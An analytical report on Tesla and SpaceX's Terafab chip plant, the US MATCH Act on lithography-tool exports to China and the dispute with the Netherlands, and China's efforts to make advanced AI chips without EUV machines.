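Tesla has also had trouble securing manufacturing capacity. Its next processor, AI5, will probably not ship in volume in 2027, according to the Italian site TecnoAndroid. The main reason is that Tesla's design partner, Global Unichip of Taiwan, reportedly gave its limited TSMC capacity to better-paying orders from Microsoft and Google. This cannot have been Musk's original motive for the plant, which he proposed earlier, and Samsung has started trial production of AI5 in Texas. But a plant of his own would solve this kind of problem.

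Tesla and SpaceX may also want to save money. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics-chip market, says they hope to avoid paying a foundry's margin. At TSMC's gross margin, a wafer that costs $34 to make sells for about $100. A newcomer that ruins many of its chips could easily spend more than $100 to get the same number of working chips.

### Two sites and several budgets

Tesla broke ground in April 2026 on a research plant beside its car factory in Austin. The production complex will be built in Grimes County, north-west of Houston, and could eventually cover 100 million square feet (about nine square kilometres). The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) puts the first phase at more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs, with a state grant of $30 million. Two months earlier, when county commissioners voted four to one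 for a tax abatement, Texas Border Business' *SpaceX’s Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas* described a $55 billion project. Later phases could bring the total to $119 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*.

The first phase would be a plant of ordinary size. The newsletter writer alexintel estimates in *Intel x Elon* that a plant processing just under 80,000 wafers a month costs about $60 billion. At that rate, $16.8 billion would pay for a capacity of about 22,000 wafers a month, and the full $119 billion for about 160,000.

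A federal tax credit refunds 35 percent of the cost of a new chip plant, but only if construction begins before 31 December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined*. On $16.8 billion, the credit could be worth nearly $6 billion, so Terafab has a strong reason to start building in Grimes County before the deadline.

### Where the know-how comes from

Intel joined the project in April 2026 and is contributing 14A, the manufacturing process that will follow the 18A process it runs today. The Next Web (2026) called this the biggest outside customer win for Intel's foundry under its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. The companies have not published the terms. By December Terafab had begun to receive information about 14A, and Intel staff were helping it choose machines, according to a report by The Information summarised in 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*.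 Tesla has also hired Gary Jiang, who spent 17 years at Intel and started up new factories there. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups*, thinks he will probably oversee the transfer of 14A.

Terafab also held talks with TSMC, but a licence looks unlikely because TSMC insists on running any plant it takes part in and Musk won't give up control of his. *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the most he has offered is to rent out clean-room space.

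Memory is a bigger gap. Terafab wants 70 percent of its wafers to be memory, but it has named no partner to help make them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have little reason to license their processes to a customer that wants to replace them. Tesla has advertised for engineers to develop DRAM, which suggests it may try to create its own process. CXMT took nine years to reach its small share of the DRAM market, even with Chinese state support.

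### How long a leading-edge plant takes

Musk told investors in October 2026 that the Austin plant should produce a working test chip in May or June 2027 and that volume production should begin in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the dates "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on them, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, expects the production plant to start in late 2029 and reach volume by the middle of 2030. Its estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML*, allows 20 months for building, 17 for installing equipment and 6 for raising output.

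Those 43 months imply a start around the end of 2026. Musk's schedule leaves about two years from then, only slightly longer than SemiAnalysis allows for the building alone. TSMC, the industry's most experienced company, needed about three and a half years for its first plant in Arizona, where it was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis allows two newcomers about the same time, which may be optimistic.

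Construction is the part that Musk's companies are most likely to speed up, since they have built large factories quickly before. But a chip plant's foundations must absorb vibrations that would blur the chip patterns, and its pipes must deliver gases with impurities of no more than a few parts per billion. The newsletter techsoda counts about 40 core suppliers around TSMC's Arizona site that do such work.

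How soon Terafab can equip the plant depends on toolmakers' schedules. It has asked Japanese toolmakers to deliver within months, and Musk has thanked ASML and others for speeding up shipments. After delivery, engineers have to install hundreds of machines, connect them to gas, water and vacuum lines, and adjust each one. Intel began installing machines in October 2026 in Fab 62, an Arizona plant whose shell was already finished, and expects production by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. At Intel's pace, Terafab would have to be installing machines in Grimes County now to meet Musk's date.

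The next task is to transfer the process. A modern process has more than a thousand steps, each with settings that engineers have tuned to particular machines. Intel has long moved processes between its own plants by copying everything, down to the layout of the pipes, because small differences can spoil chips in ways that take months to trace. This sensitivity also makes it costly to change partners once the machines are installed.

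Intel has not finished 14A either. It plans trial production in 2028 and volume production in 2029, according to Futurum's *Will Intel Foundry’s High-NA EUV Lead Compound Into a 14A Advantage?* On Musk's timetable, Terafab would be mass-producing 14A chips before Intel does. Terafab could start with 18A, which a Japanese news agency reports it is also working to adopt, but the plant would then need further work to run 14A.

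The last stage is raising the yield. Intel's 18A yield has improved by about 7 percent a month, the industry average, according to Borecraft's *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren’t running the same race anymore*. If that is a relative rate, a plant that starts at a hypothetical 30 percent reaches 45 percent after six months and 68 percent after a year. The yield of TSMC's 2 nm process was somewhere between the mid-60s and mid-70s in percent when it entered volume production. Intel can pass on what it has learned, but Terafab would be learning with a new workforce. TrendForce reports that even Intel has had to leave part of Fab 52, its newest working plant, unused until 18A yields mature, which it expects in early 2027.

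Terafab's schedule has already changed. In August 2026 Jon Peddie Research listed small-batch production of AI5 at the Austin plant for late 2026 or early 2027. By October the goal was to make a simple memory-circuit test chip in mid-2027. SemiAnalysis expects the Austin building to take 15 months and its equipment another six, so the first wafers would come in about January 2028.

### What a million wafers a month would make

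Terafab has told equipment makers that it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032 or soon after, 700,000 of them for memory and 300,000 for processors. The memory wafers alone would match Samsung's entire DRAM capacity. Terafab's stated aim of producing a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of AI chips a year is inconsistent with these wafer targets.

Patel's estimate of 55,000 leading-edge processor wafers and 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt gives one check:

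processors: 300,000 × 12 ÷ 55,000 ≈ 65 gigawatts a year

memory: 700,000 × 12 ÷ 170,000 ≈ 49 gigawatts a year

Memory would run out first, so the plant could supply about 49 gigawatts, a twentieth of its one-terawatt goal. The brokerage Bernstein estimated lower needs for a full terawatt, about 25 million processor wafers and 16 million HBM wafers, according to an analysis by Tom's Hardware. Bernstein's memory estimate counted only HBM, which probably explains part of the difference in memory.

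| | Wafers a month | Gigawatts a year (Patel) | Gigawatts a year (Bernstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 300,000 | 65 | 144 |
| Memory | 700,000 | 49 | 525 |

On Bernstein's figures, processors would run out first, at 144 gigawatts. Either result would be several times the 20 gigawatts that Musk thinks the whole world was making when he launched the project.

More efficient chips would not close the gap, because a gigawatt measures the power that chips draw. If chips do the same computing with less power, it takes more wafers to use a gigawatt, though each gigawatt provides more computing. Terafab would get more gigawatts from each wafer by raising yields or by running chips hotter, as Musk intends to do in space. By Patel's figures, 300,000 processor wafers would support about 200 gigawatts a year if each wafer had 50% more working chips and each chip drew twice the power.

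Tesla can more easily reduce its use of memory wafers. It has already cut AI5's memory to 96 gigabytes from the 144 it first discussed, and it plans to build much more memory into its later processors, which would use processor wafers instead.

The reported machine orders raise similar doubts. Terafab told ASML in the summer of 2026 that it might need up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030. With Patel's figures (20 EUV passes for a processor wafer, about five for a memory wafer and 75 wafers an hour), making a million wafers a month would take about 190 machines. A hundred would be enough only if each averaged about 150 wafers an hour, which is possible but twice what Patel assumes. A hundred machines would cost $40 billion at the reported price of $400 million each, or $27 billion at ASML's recent average price. Both sums exceed the budget for the first phase.

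### What money bought earlier entrants

Rapidus of Japan is the closest precedent for Terafab. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022, and the government has provided most of its money. It licensed a 2 nm process from IBM, broke ground in Hokkaido in September 2023, received an EUV machine in December 2024 and showed working transistors in July 2025, 22 months after breaking ground. At the same pace, Terafab's Austin plant would have working transistors in February 2028, close to what SemiAnalysis expects. Rapidus plans volume production for 2027, at a total cost of about 5 trillion yen ($32 billion), but it has not yet shown that it can make chips in quantity at a good yield.

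Hongxin, a Wuhan company, shows how badly such a project can go. It planned to invest 128 billion yuan, hired TSMC's former head of research as its chief executive and received an ASML immersion machine in 2019. It then pledged the machine as collateral for a bank loan. The local government took over the company in 2020, and Hongxin closed the following year without having sold a chip.

Intel had experience, machines and plants when it began a new push in 2021 to make chips for other companies, but it lacked outside customers. Its foundry business lost more than $13 billion in 2024. Intel slowed construction in Ohio to save money, and Borecraft's *Intel’s post-18A roadmap hangs on landing 14A foundry customers* says the plant there, once due to open in 2025, may not operate until 2031 or 2032. By late 2026, however, Intel could meet only about half the demand for its chips, according to Hardwareluxx's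 *Erste Tools in Intels Fab 62 in Arizona* (2026).

In each case money bought buildings, machines and senior staff within two or three years, and Rapidus also bought a process. Good yields took longer, and Intel's spending did not win the trust of outside chip designers. Terafab has an advantage over Intel because its owners will use the chips themselves and can promise to take them before the plant works. But they cannot put faulty chips in cars, and they can buy from Samsung instead, so the promise depends on how long Musk will accept losses.

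### Does a new buyer add machines or take them?

Until about 2028, Terafab will mostly take machines that other chipmakers would have used, since ASML has almost no 2027 output left to sell. ASML is studying whether it can make 110 machines in 2028. If it does and stays at that rate, it will make about 415 from 2027 through 2030, and Terafab's 100 would be almost a quarter of them.

Reports conflict on whether ASML is building for Terafab. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that the company's plans for 2027 and 2028 took Terafab's demand into account, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*. The December reports, which rely on unnamed insiders, say that ASML left almost all of that demand out of its internal forecasts because it thought the plan too ambitious. Both could be true if ASML has allowed for the first few machines but not for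 a hundred.

ASML and its suppliers will not expand to meet a demand forecast that ASML doubts. A large nonrefundable deposit from Terafab would be more convincing, since ASML would lose less if the plant never opened. ASML can respond to firm demand to some extent. It is cutting the time to build and test a machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The same clean rooms could then turn out about 40 percent more machines if the mirrors and other parts arrived on time.

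An EUV machine delivered to an unfinished plant sits idle when another chipmaker could have used it. Terafab's first EUV machine was due at the end of 2026, but delivery has slipped to early 2027 because the test line is not ready, according to 快科技's *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026). If SemiAnalysis is right about the Austin building, the machine could still wait there for months. By Patel's figures, every six months that an EUV machine sits idle reduces AI chip output by about 0.15 gigawatts.

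Terafab could add to the world's chip supply after 2030 if it leads ASML and other toolmakers to expand more than they would have for the established chipmakers' orders alone. Tesla is discussing having Intel make Tesla's next AI chips if Terafab runs late. Intel is already short of capacity, so Tesla would again be competing with other customers for space in another company's plants.

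## The MATCH Act and the dispute over selling lithography machines to China

Terafab can buy EUV machines if it has the money and ASML has the capacity, but Chinese companies cannot, because the Dutch government refuses to license the export. Chinese chipmakers do buy ASML's older immersion machines, and in December 2026 the United States Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would stop most of those sales. Because the machines are Dutch, the bill has brought the United States into conflict with the Netherlands as well as China.

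### How the controls grew

SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered an EUV machine in 2018. The United States could not block the sale because the machine had too little American content to fall under its export rules, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed in 2019, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker.

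In October 2022 the United States began to require licences to export advanced AI chips to China, or chipmaking tools to Chinese plants that make advanced processors or memory. It also barred Americans from helping those plants, so the large American toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) had to withdraw their engineers. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own licence rules in 2023. Japan's covered 23 types of equipment, and the Dutch rules covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines.

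In October 2023 the United States tightened its export limits on chips and claimed authority over shipments of two older ASML lithography models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024. Three months later the United States added high-bandwidth memory, more types of tool and 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its controls. The controls on tools have not changed in substance since then, according to the ChinaTalk newsletter article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

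### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American export rules apply to some goods that never enter the United States. Under one test, a foreign product needs an American licence to go to China if controlled American parts and software make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. Suppose an immersion machine sells for $80 million and contains $8 million of controlled American parts. Its share is 10 percent, so under this test it would not need a licence at the usual threshold but would need one if the threshold were zero.

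The other test, the *foreign direct product rule*, depends on how the product was made. The United States claims authority over a foreign product if it was made directly with American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was. Almost every chip in the world comes from a plant with American tools, and every lithography machine contains chips, so the rule, read broadly, covers nearly all of these machines.

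The American government has no authority over Dutch customs officers, but it can fine ASML, seize its American assets or cut it off from American suppliers. ASML builds its EUV light sources in San Diego, so it could not ignore the threat of these penalties for long. Washington has mostly avoided using this power so far. When it extended the direct product rule to chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The MATCH Act would make that exemption depend on how strict those controls are.

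### What the bill requires

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the House on 2 April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Senators from both parties introduced a Senate version on 13 April (U.S. Senate, 2026).

Both bills ban sales to anyone in China of tools that no Chinese firm makes in volume at comparable quality. These include every immersion DUV machine and the tools that etch and fill the holes through HBM dies. Both bills also ban supplying almost any equipment to Chinese plants that make advanced chips, and to all plants belonging to SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Plants that foreign companies already own in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, are exempt from the countrywide ban.

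The Commerce Department currently judges many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies case by case and can approve licences. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, naming the companies in a statute would remove this discretion and automatically cover any subsidiaries created later.

American diplomats would first ask the allies to adopt equivalent controls. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would impose American controls on its exports that contained any American content, however little.

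The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the bill before approving it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records. The committee worked from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which differs from the original bills on several points:

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 22 April |
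|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for new tools | refused | refused | normally refused |
| Servicing at listed plants | licence needed, and refused | licence needed, and refused | licence needed |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | the same five | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | after five years | none | after five years |

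Huawei's and Hua Hong's plants would still fall under the committee text if they make advanced chips.

ChinaTalk considers the House and Senate versions identical in substance, but they also differ in how they treat an ally reluctant to match American controls. The House texts impose the controls unless officials can certify that every supplier country has matched them. Under the Senate bill, officials must first certify that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would materially harm American security. A president who wanted to spare the Netherlands could decline to make that finding, though the bill does not explicitly offer this option.

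### The bill in December 2026

The sponsors have attached the act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, reports that the Senate's leaders agreed in July to include it in a package of amendments with two other chip bills. The defence bill's passage was uncertain at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, and that a motion to open debate in the Senate failed 50 to 46. Senate Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to the war with Iran, but the chip measures had support in both parties.

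House and Senate negotiators then worked out a joint text. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the three chip bills. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. In the joint text, the MATCH Act would require ASML and other toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, but it would no longer require officials to refuse it.

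By 5 December the negotiators had not published the joint text and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress expects to vote before the holiday recess. The deadline for allies was still unclear. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) gives it as 150 days, while Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives it as eight months, which matches the House committee's 240 days.

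### What the sponsors point to

China bought far more lithography machines after the controls began. Chinese customers accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. By one estimate, Chinese plants now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. If the 170 or more machines added since then are immersion machines, which cost roughly $80 million each, the total cost was over $13 billion.

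Some of those machines make AI processors for Huawei. The same immersion machine can make 28 nm chips or, with extra exposures, chips with much finer features, so the destination on an export licence is a poor guide to what the machine will make. This is the best argument for controlling the machine across all of China. In a statement published in the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts, the lead Senate sponsor, adds that Chinese firms use front companies to get around rules aimed at particular companies.

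The sponsors also consider it unfair that American toolmakers have been unable to service advanced Chinese plants since 2022, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still service them.

House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast goes further in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), saying that without these tools China "can't make their own chips". But a ban on new sales would leave China with the 340 machines it has. It would limit how much China can expand its output of advanced chips, and Bernstein thinks that SMIC cannot print finer features with its existing tools. Only a ban on servicing could reduce China's current output.

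### What ASML stands to lose

ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall from 29.1 percent in 2025 to about 20 percent in 2026, a share worth nearly €9 billion on its own forecast. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). According to 葉, the bank JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, 10 percent of ASML's 2028 revenue, probably in part because ASML could still sell China its simpler machines.

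ASML's main public argument is that the restrictions would speed up China's development of rival technology, as its finance chief, Dassen, said in October (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML has an obvious interest in this view, but some evidence supports it. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, as the controls tightened.

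That figure cannot show how much of the rise the controls caused, since the Chinese government was already subsidising toolmakers. It also combines types of tools in which China has made very different progress. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese machines for etching and depositing material are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, but China has no lithography machine of a comparable standard. The best-known Chinese immersion lithography machine, from the Shanghai company SMEE, is not confirmed to be in production use.

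A ban could give SMEE the factory experience that ASML's rivals lack. Chinese plants have little reason to risk a production line on an unreliable local machine while they can buy from ASML, but if they lost that option, they would have reason to use even a poor one.

A ban would affect much more than AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and appliances, and it needs immersion machines to make more. CXMT needs them too, so a ban would slow one of the few sources of extra memory during the present shortage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would gain, and phone makers would pay more for memory.

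### The Dutch and European objection

The Dutch government already restricts ASML's exports, and it objects to another country doing so. On 18 November it called the MATCH Act's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that he aimed to keep the bill from passing. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, backed the Dutch and said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. After the US offered a concession on servicing, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on 4 December that his government's position had not changed and that it would look at ways to counter the bill if it became law (Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*).

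The EU could respond with its *blocking statute*, which since 1996 has forbidden European companies to obey foreign sanctions listed in an annex. If the EU added the MATCH Act to the annex, ASML would have to break either European or American law, so the Dutch government might hesitate to request the listing.

A similar clash occurred in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to block a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe by ordering American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on it. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk considers the comparison weak because the pipeline was vital to Europe's energy supply, while the MATCH Act threatens the income of a few companies and follows years of negotiation. The Dutch have also tolerated American claims of this kind before, as they did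 over the two older machines in 2023.

However, after the United States claimed authority over two models, the Dutch brought both under their own rules within a year. The newsletter Amuse on X takes this as proof that the president can already get what the bill's sponsors want by bargaining. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the newsletter argues that Congress should not decide in advance which Dutch offers the president may accept.

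ChinaTalk sees an advantage in settling the matter by law, because officials can then tell China, and presumably the Netherlands, that Congress has left them no choice. A fixed deadline makes the American threat more believable, but it also leaves the president less to offer, since the committee's version of the bill forbids using its one extension to accept allied rules weaker than the American ones.

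### China's counter-threat

China can punish companies that comply with American export controls. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese firms, and a firm harmed by such measures can sue in a Chinese court. ASML has offices, spare parts and staff in China. If American officials withheld a licence to repair SMIC's machines, ASML could face claims in China for refusing the work or penalties in the United States for doing it.

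China has acted against foreign companies on similar grounds. In February 2025 it put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its list of "unreliable entities" after accusing it of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang, a region whose goods American law largely bars from the United States. But a heavy penalty on ASML would hurt China's own chip plants, because they cannot replace the company's machines the way shoppers can replace Calvin Klein clothes. China is more likely to retaliate against the United States directly, for instance through its export controls on metals and rare earths.

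### What a machine loses without its maker

The most disputed part of the bill concerns servicing machines that China already owns. The bill defines servicing to include repair, calibration, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and advice on adjusting the process. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff permanently at their customers' plants to do this work. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the affected tools would stop working within a year without servicing, though ChinaTalk itself does not expect Chinese plants to halt.

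An unserviced machine would at first lose only future improvements, such as software that raises its speed. Over the following weeks and months its settings would drift, because engineers would no longer be measuring and correcting small shifts in the lens, the laser and the moving stages. A drift of a nanometre or two matters little for a coarse layer printed in one exposure. But advanced processors made without EUV need several exposures for one fine layer, and each has to line up with the last, so these processors would probably be the first to show faults.

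Parts that wear out come next, and the laser is the clearest case. Take a laser that fires 6,000 pulses a second and runs 40 percent of the time, and suppose that its discharge chamber lasts 40 billion pulses. In a year it fires

6,000 × 31.5 million × 0.4 ≈ 76 billion pulses

so the plant needs a new chamber about every six months. The chamber's life is an assumption, but it shows why experts speak of a year. How long a plant could last would depend mainly on how many chambers it had in store, and the bill gives it at least 150 days' warning to buy more. Rarer failures, such as a damaged lens from Zeiss, could finish a machine off, unless the plant took the part from another machine.

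Chinese plants could replace much of the labour needed to service these machines, because the engineers who do this work in China are mostly Chinese and many work for local subcontractors. If their employers left, the engineers would stay, probably for higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers come from Cymer, which ASML owns, and from Gigaphoton of Japan, and ChinaTalk finds the bill unclear on whether either company could keep supplying them. Beijing RSLaser makes a Chinese alternative, and unauthorised copies of other parts are common in the industry.

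Chinese advanced plants lost their American service engineers in October 2022, and four years later they are making more advanced chips than before. This counts against the prediction of a sudden halt. It is weaker evidence about lithography, because Chinese firms make good substitutes for many American tools, and ASML's engineers never left.

A gradual loss of machines is therefore more likely than a halt. If 340 machines failed at a rate of 10 percent a year, about 250 would remain after three years, but at a rate of one third a year, only about 100 would. Chinese plants could also move machines from 28 nm lines to making AI processors, which requires the same type. Chips for cars and appliances would then run short first, and AI chips, the target of the law, might be the last to run short.

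The bill's critics also expect a servicing ban to help Chinese firms learn how the machines work. Hindustan Times quotes a lithography specialist, writing under the name Lithos Graphein, who thinks the machines ASML could no longer service would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data, which would give it ASML's practical experience with several hundred machines.

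A Chinese plant that took a lithography machine apart today to copy it would risk losing ASML's help with all its other machines, because ASML's engineers are on site and could notice. If the engineers left, that deterrent would disappear. Copying would still be slow, since taking a lens out of a machine does not show how Zeiss polished it.

The licence requirement in the December text could avoid some of this, depending on how American officials use it. If they approve routine repairs, Chinese plants would keep running and have less reason to train replacements. Officials would also learn from each application which machine is in which plant and what is wrong with it. The same office could then both watch a Chinese plant and cut it off, combining Farrell and Newman's two effects. That prospect might persuade Chinese firms to do without ASML's help whenever they can.

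### Concentration and the governing of AI hardware

Some researchers value the concentrated supply of chips and machines because it makes AI easier to regulate, a reason that has little to do with China. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can regulate computing hardware more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold. Very few companies can make the best chips, so a rule that binds those companies affects nearly every large AI developer in the world.

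The two chip bills accompanying the MATCH Act rely on there being few suppliers of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to include a way to track them. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips like NVIDIA's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of chips in other countries. On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can report where its processors are. If twenty companies in ten countries made equivalent chips, a buyer who disliked these conditions could go elsewhere. The small number of producers would also make a future agreement between the United States and China to limit AI easier to check, since inspectors would have only a few dozen plants to watch.

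But using the concentration to shut others out gives them a reason to end it. American satellite makers faced this problem after 1999, when Congress put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by advertising satellites free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several. The MATCH Act's zero threshold gives toolmakers a similar incentive, because a single American part would bring a machine under American control. ASML cannot soon do without its San Diego factory, but smaller Japanese and European suppliers may find it easier to avoid American parts.

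Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on timing. Suppose China would start making good immersion machines in volume in 2036 if it could still buy ASML's, but in 2032 under a ban. The ban would hold back Chinese chipmaking from 2027 to 2032, but would leave the United States and its allies with less influence from 2032 to 2036. These dates are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones. In this example, someone who expects the most dangerous advances in AI before 2032 would support the ban, while someone who expects them later, or who hopes for a treaty that both countries can verify, would have reason to oppose it.

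## China's effort to make advanced chips without the restricted machines

The harm to China from a ban on immersion machines would depend on what Chinese companies can do without ASML. They already make AI processors without EUV machines by sending each wafer through older machines many more times. State-backed groups are also trying to build their own lithography machines.

### Printing one layer in several exposures

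An immersion machine cannot print features much narrower than 40 nanometres in one exposure. The finest wires on a 7 nm-class chip are about 20 nanometres wide, with gaps of about the same width ("7 nm" is only the name of a generation). Chipmakers print these wires with *multiple patterning*, which spreads one layer over several exposures.

In the simplest version, the chipmaker splits the pattern between two masks. The first mask prints every other line, so the lines are far enough apart for the machine to keep them separate, and an etching tool cuts them into the material below. The wafer then gets a new coat of photoresist and returns to the lithography machine, where the second mask prints the missing lines, which have to land exactly halfway between the first ones. If the second exposure is 4 nanometres off, one gap shrinks from 20 nanometres to 16 and the next grows to 24, and current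 may leak across the narrow one.

Another version avoids most of that risk. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary ridges. Other tools coat the ridges with a thin film, then strip away everything except the film on the ridges' sides. Each ridge leaves two thin walls, which mark out two lines, and repeating the process gives four. But the film runs all the way around each ridge, so the plant needs further exposures to cut the loops into separate wires.

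The extra exposures use up the machines' time. Suppose a plant's immersion machines can make 400,000 exposures a month. If a 28 nm chip has ten fine layers that take one exposure each, the plant can process 40,000 wafers a month. If a 7 nm-class chip has ten fine layers that take four exposures each, the same machines can process only 10,000. The plant also needs more tools for coating, etching, cleaning and measuring to make the 7 nm-class chip.

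Small losses also compound. If each of the 30 extra exposures ruins 1 percent of the chips, 74 percent survive (0.99³⁰). At 2 percent, only 55 percent survive. These numbers are invented, since chipmakers keep the real ones secret.

Defects lower the yield of AI processors more than that of phone chips, because one defect can ruin a whole die and a larger die is more likely to have one. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone dies of 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work (0.7 to the power of 800/137). Huawei, which designs China's leading AI processors, the Ascend series, has responded by shrinking its dies. The Ascend 910C of 2025 has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. With the defect density in Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the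 yield from 18 to 35 percent and nearly double the working silicon on each wafer.

### What SMIC and Huawei make in 2026

SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. That is half the density of the TSMC process NVIDIA uses for Rubin. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has begun making 7 nm-class chips on a small scale, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

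Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes differ by a factor of three. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) cites the lowest estimate, from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. SemiAnalysis gives the highest and calls it conservative. The estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* covers a wider range of processes.

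| Source | What it counts | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | China's advanced output, early 2026 | under 20,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC, 7 nm and below, end of 2025 | 45,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC, 7 nm and below, 2026 | 60,000 |
| Tom's Hardware | 22 nm and below, 2026 | 50,000–60,000 or more |
| heise online | Hua Hong, 7 nm, end of 2026 | several thousand |

China's targets are much higher. Nikkei's sources say China aims to make 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years and to add another 500,000 by 2030. China has enough immersion machines for the first target. If each wafer takes 40 exposures and a machine makes 150 an hour for 90 percent of the time, 100,000 wafers a month would need about 40 machines. The full 600,000 would need about 240 of China's 340 or more machines, most of which now make other chips.

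Yields are low. About four in five of the dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, fail to meet the required standard, according to Tom's Hardware.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It expects half to be the 950PR, which uses slower memory in place of HBM. About 430,000 would be older 910Cs that rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and 320,000 would be the 950DT, about three quarters of which would use Chinese HBM. According to IEEE ComSoc, Huawei's own projections are hard to check because they include dies already in stock and internal guesses about yield. The 2025 figure overstates what China could make by itself because many of that year's dies came from TSMC, which had sold Huawei about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through a front company, Sophgo.

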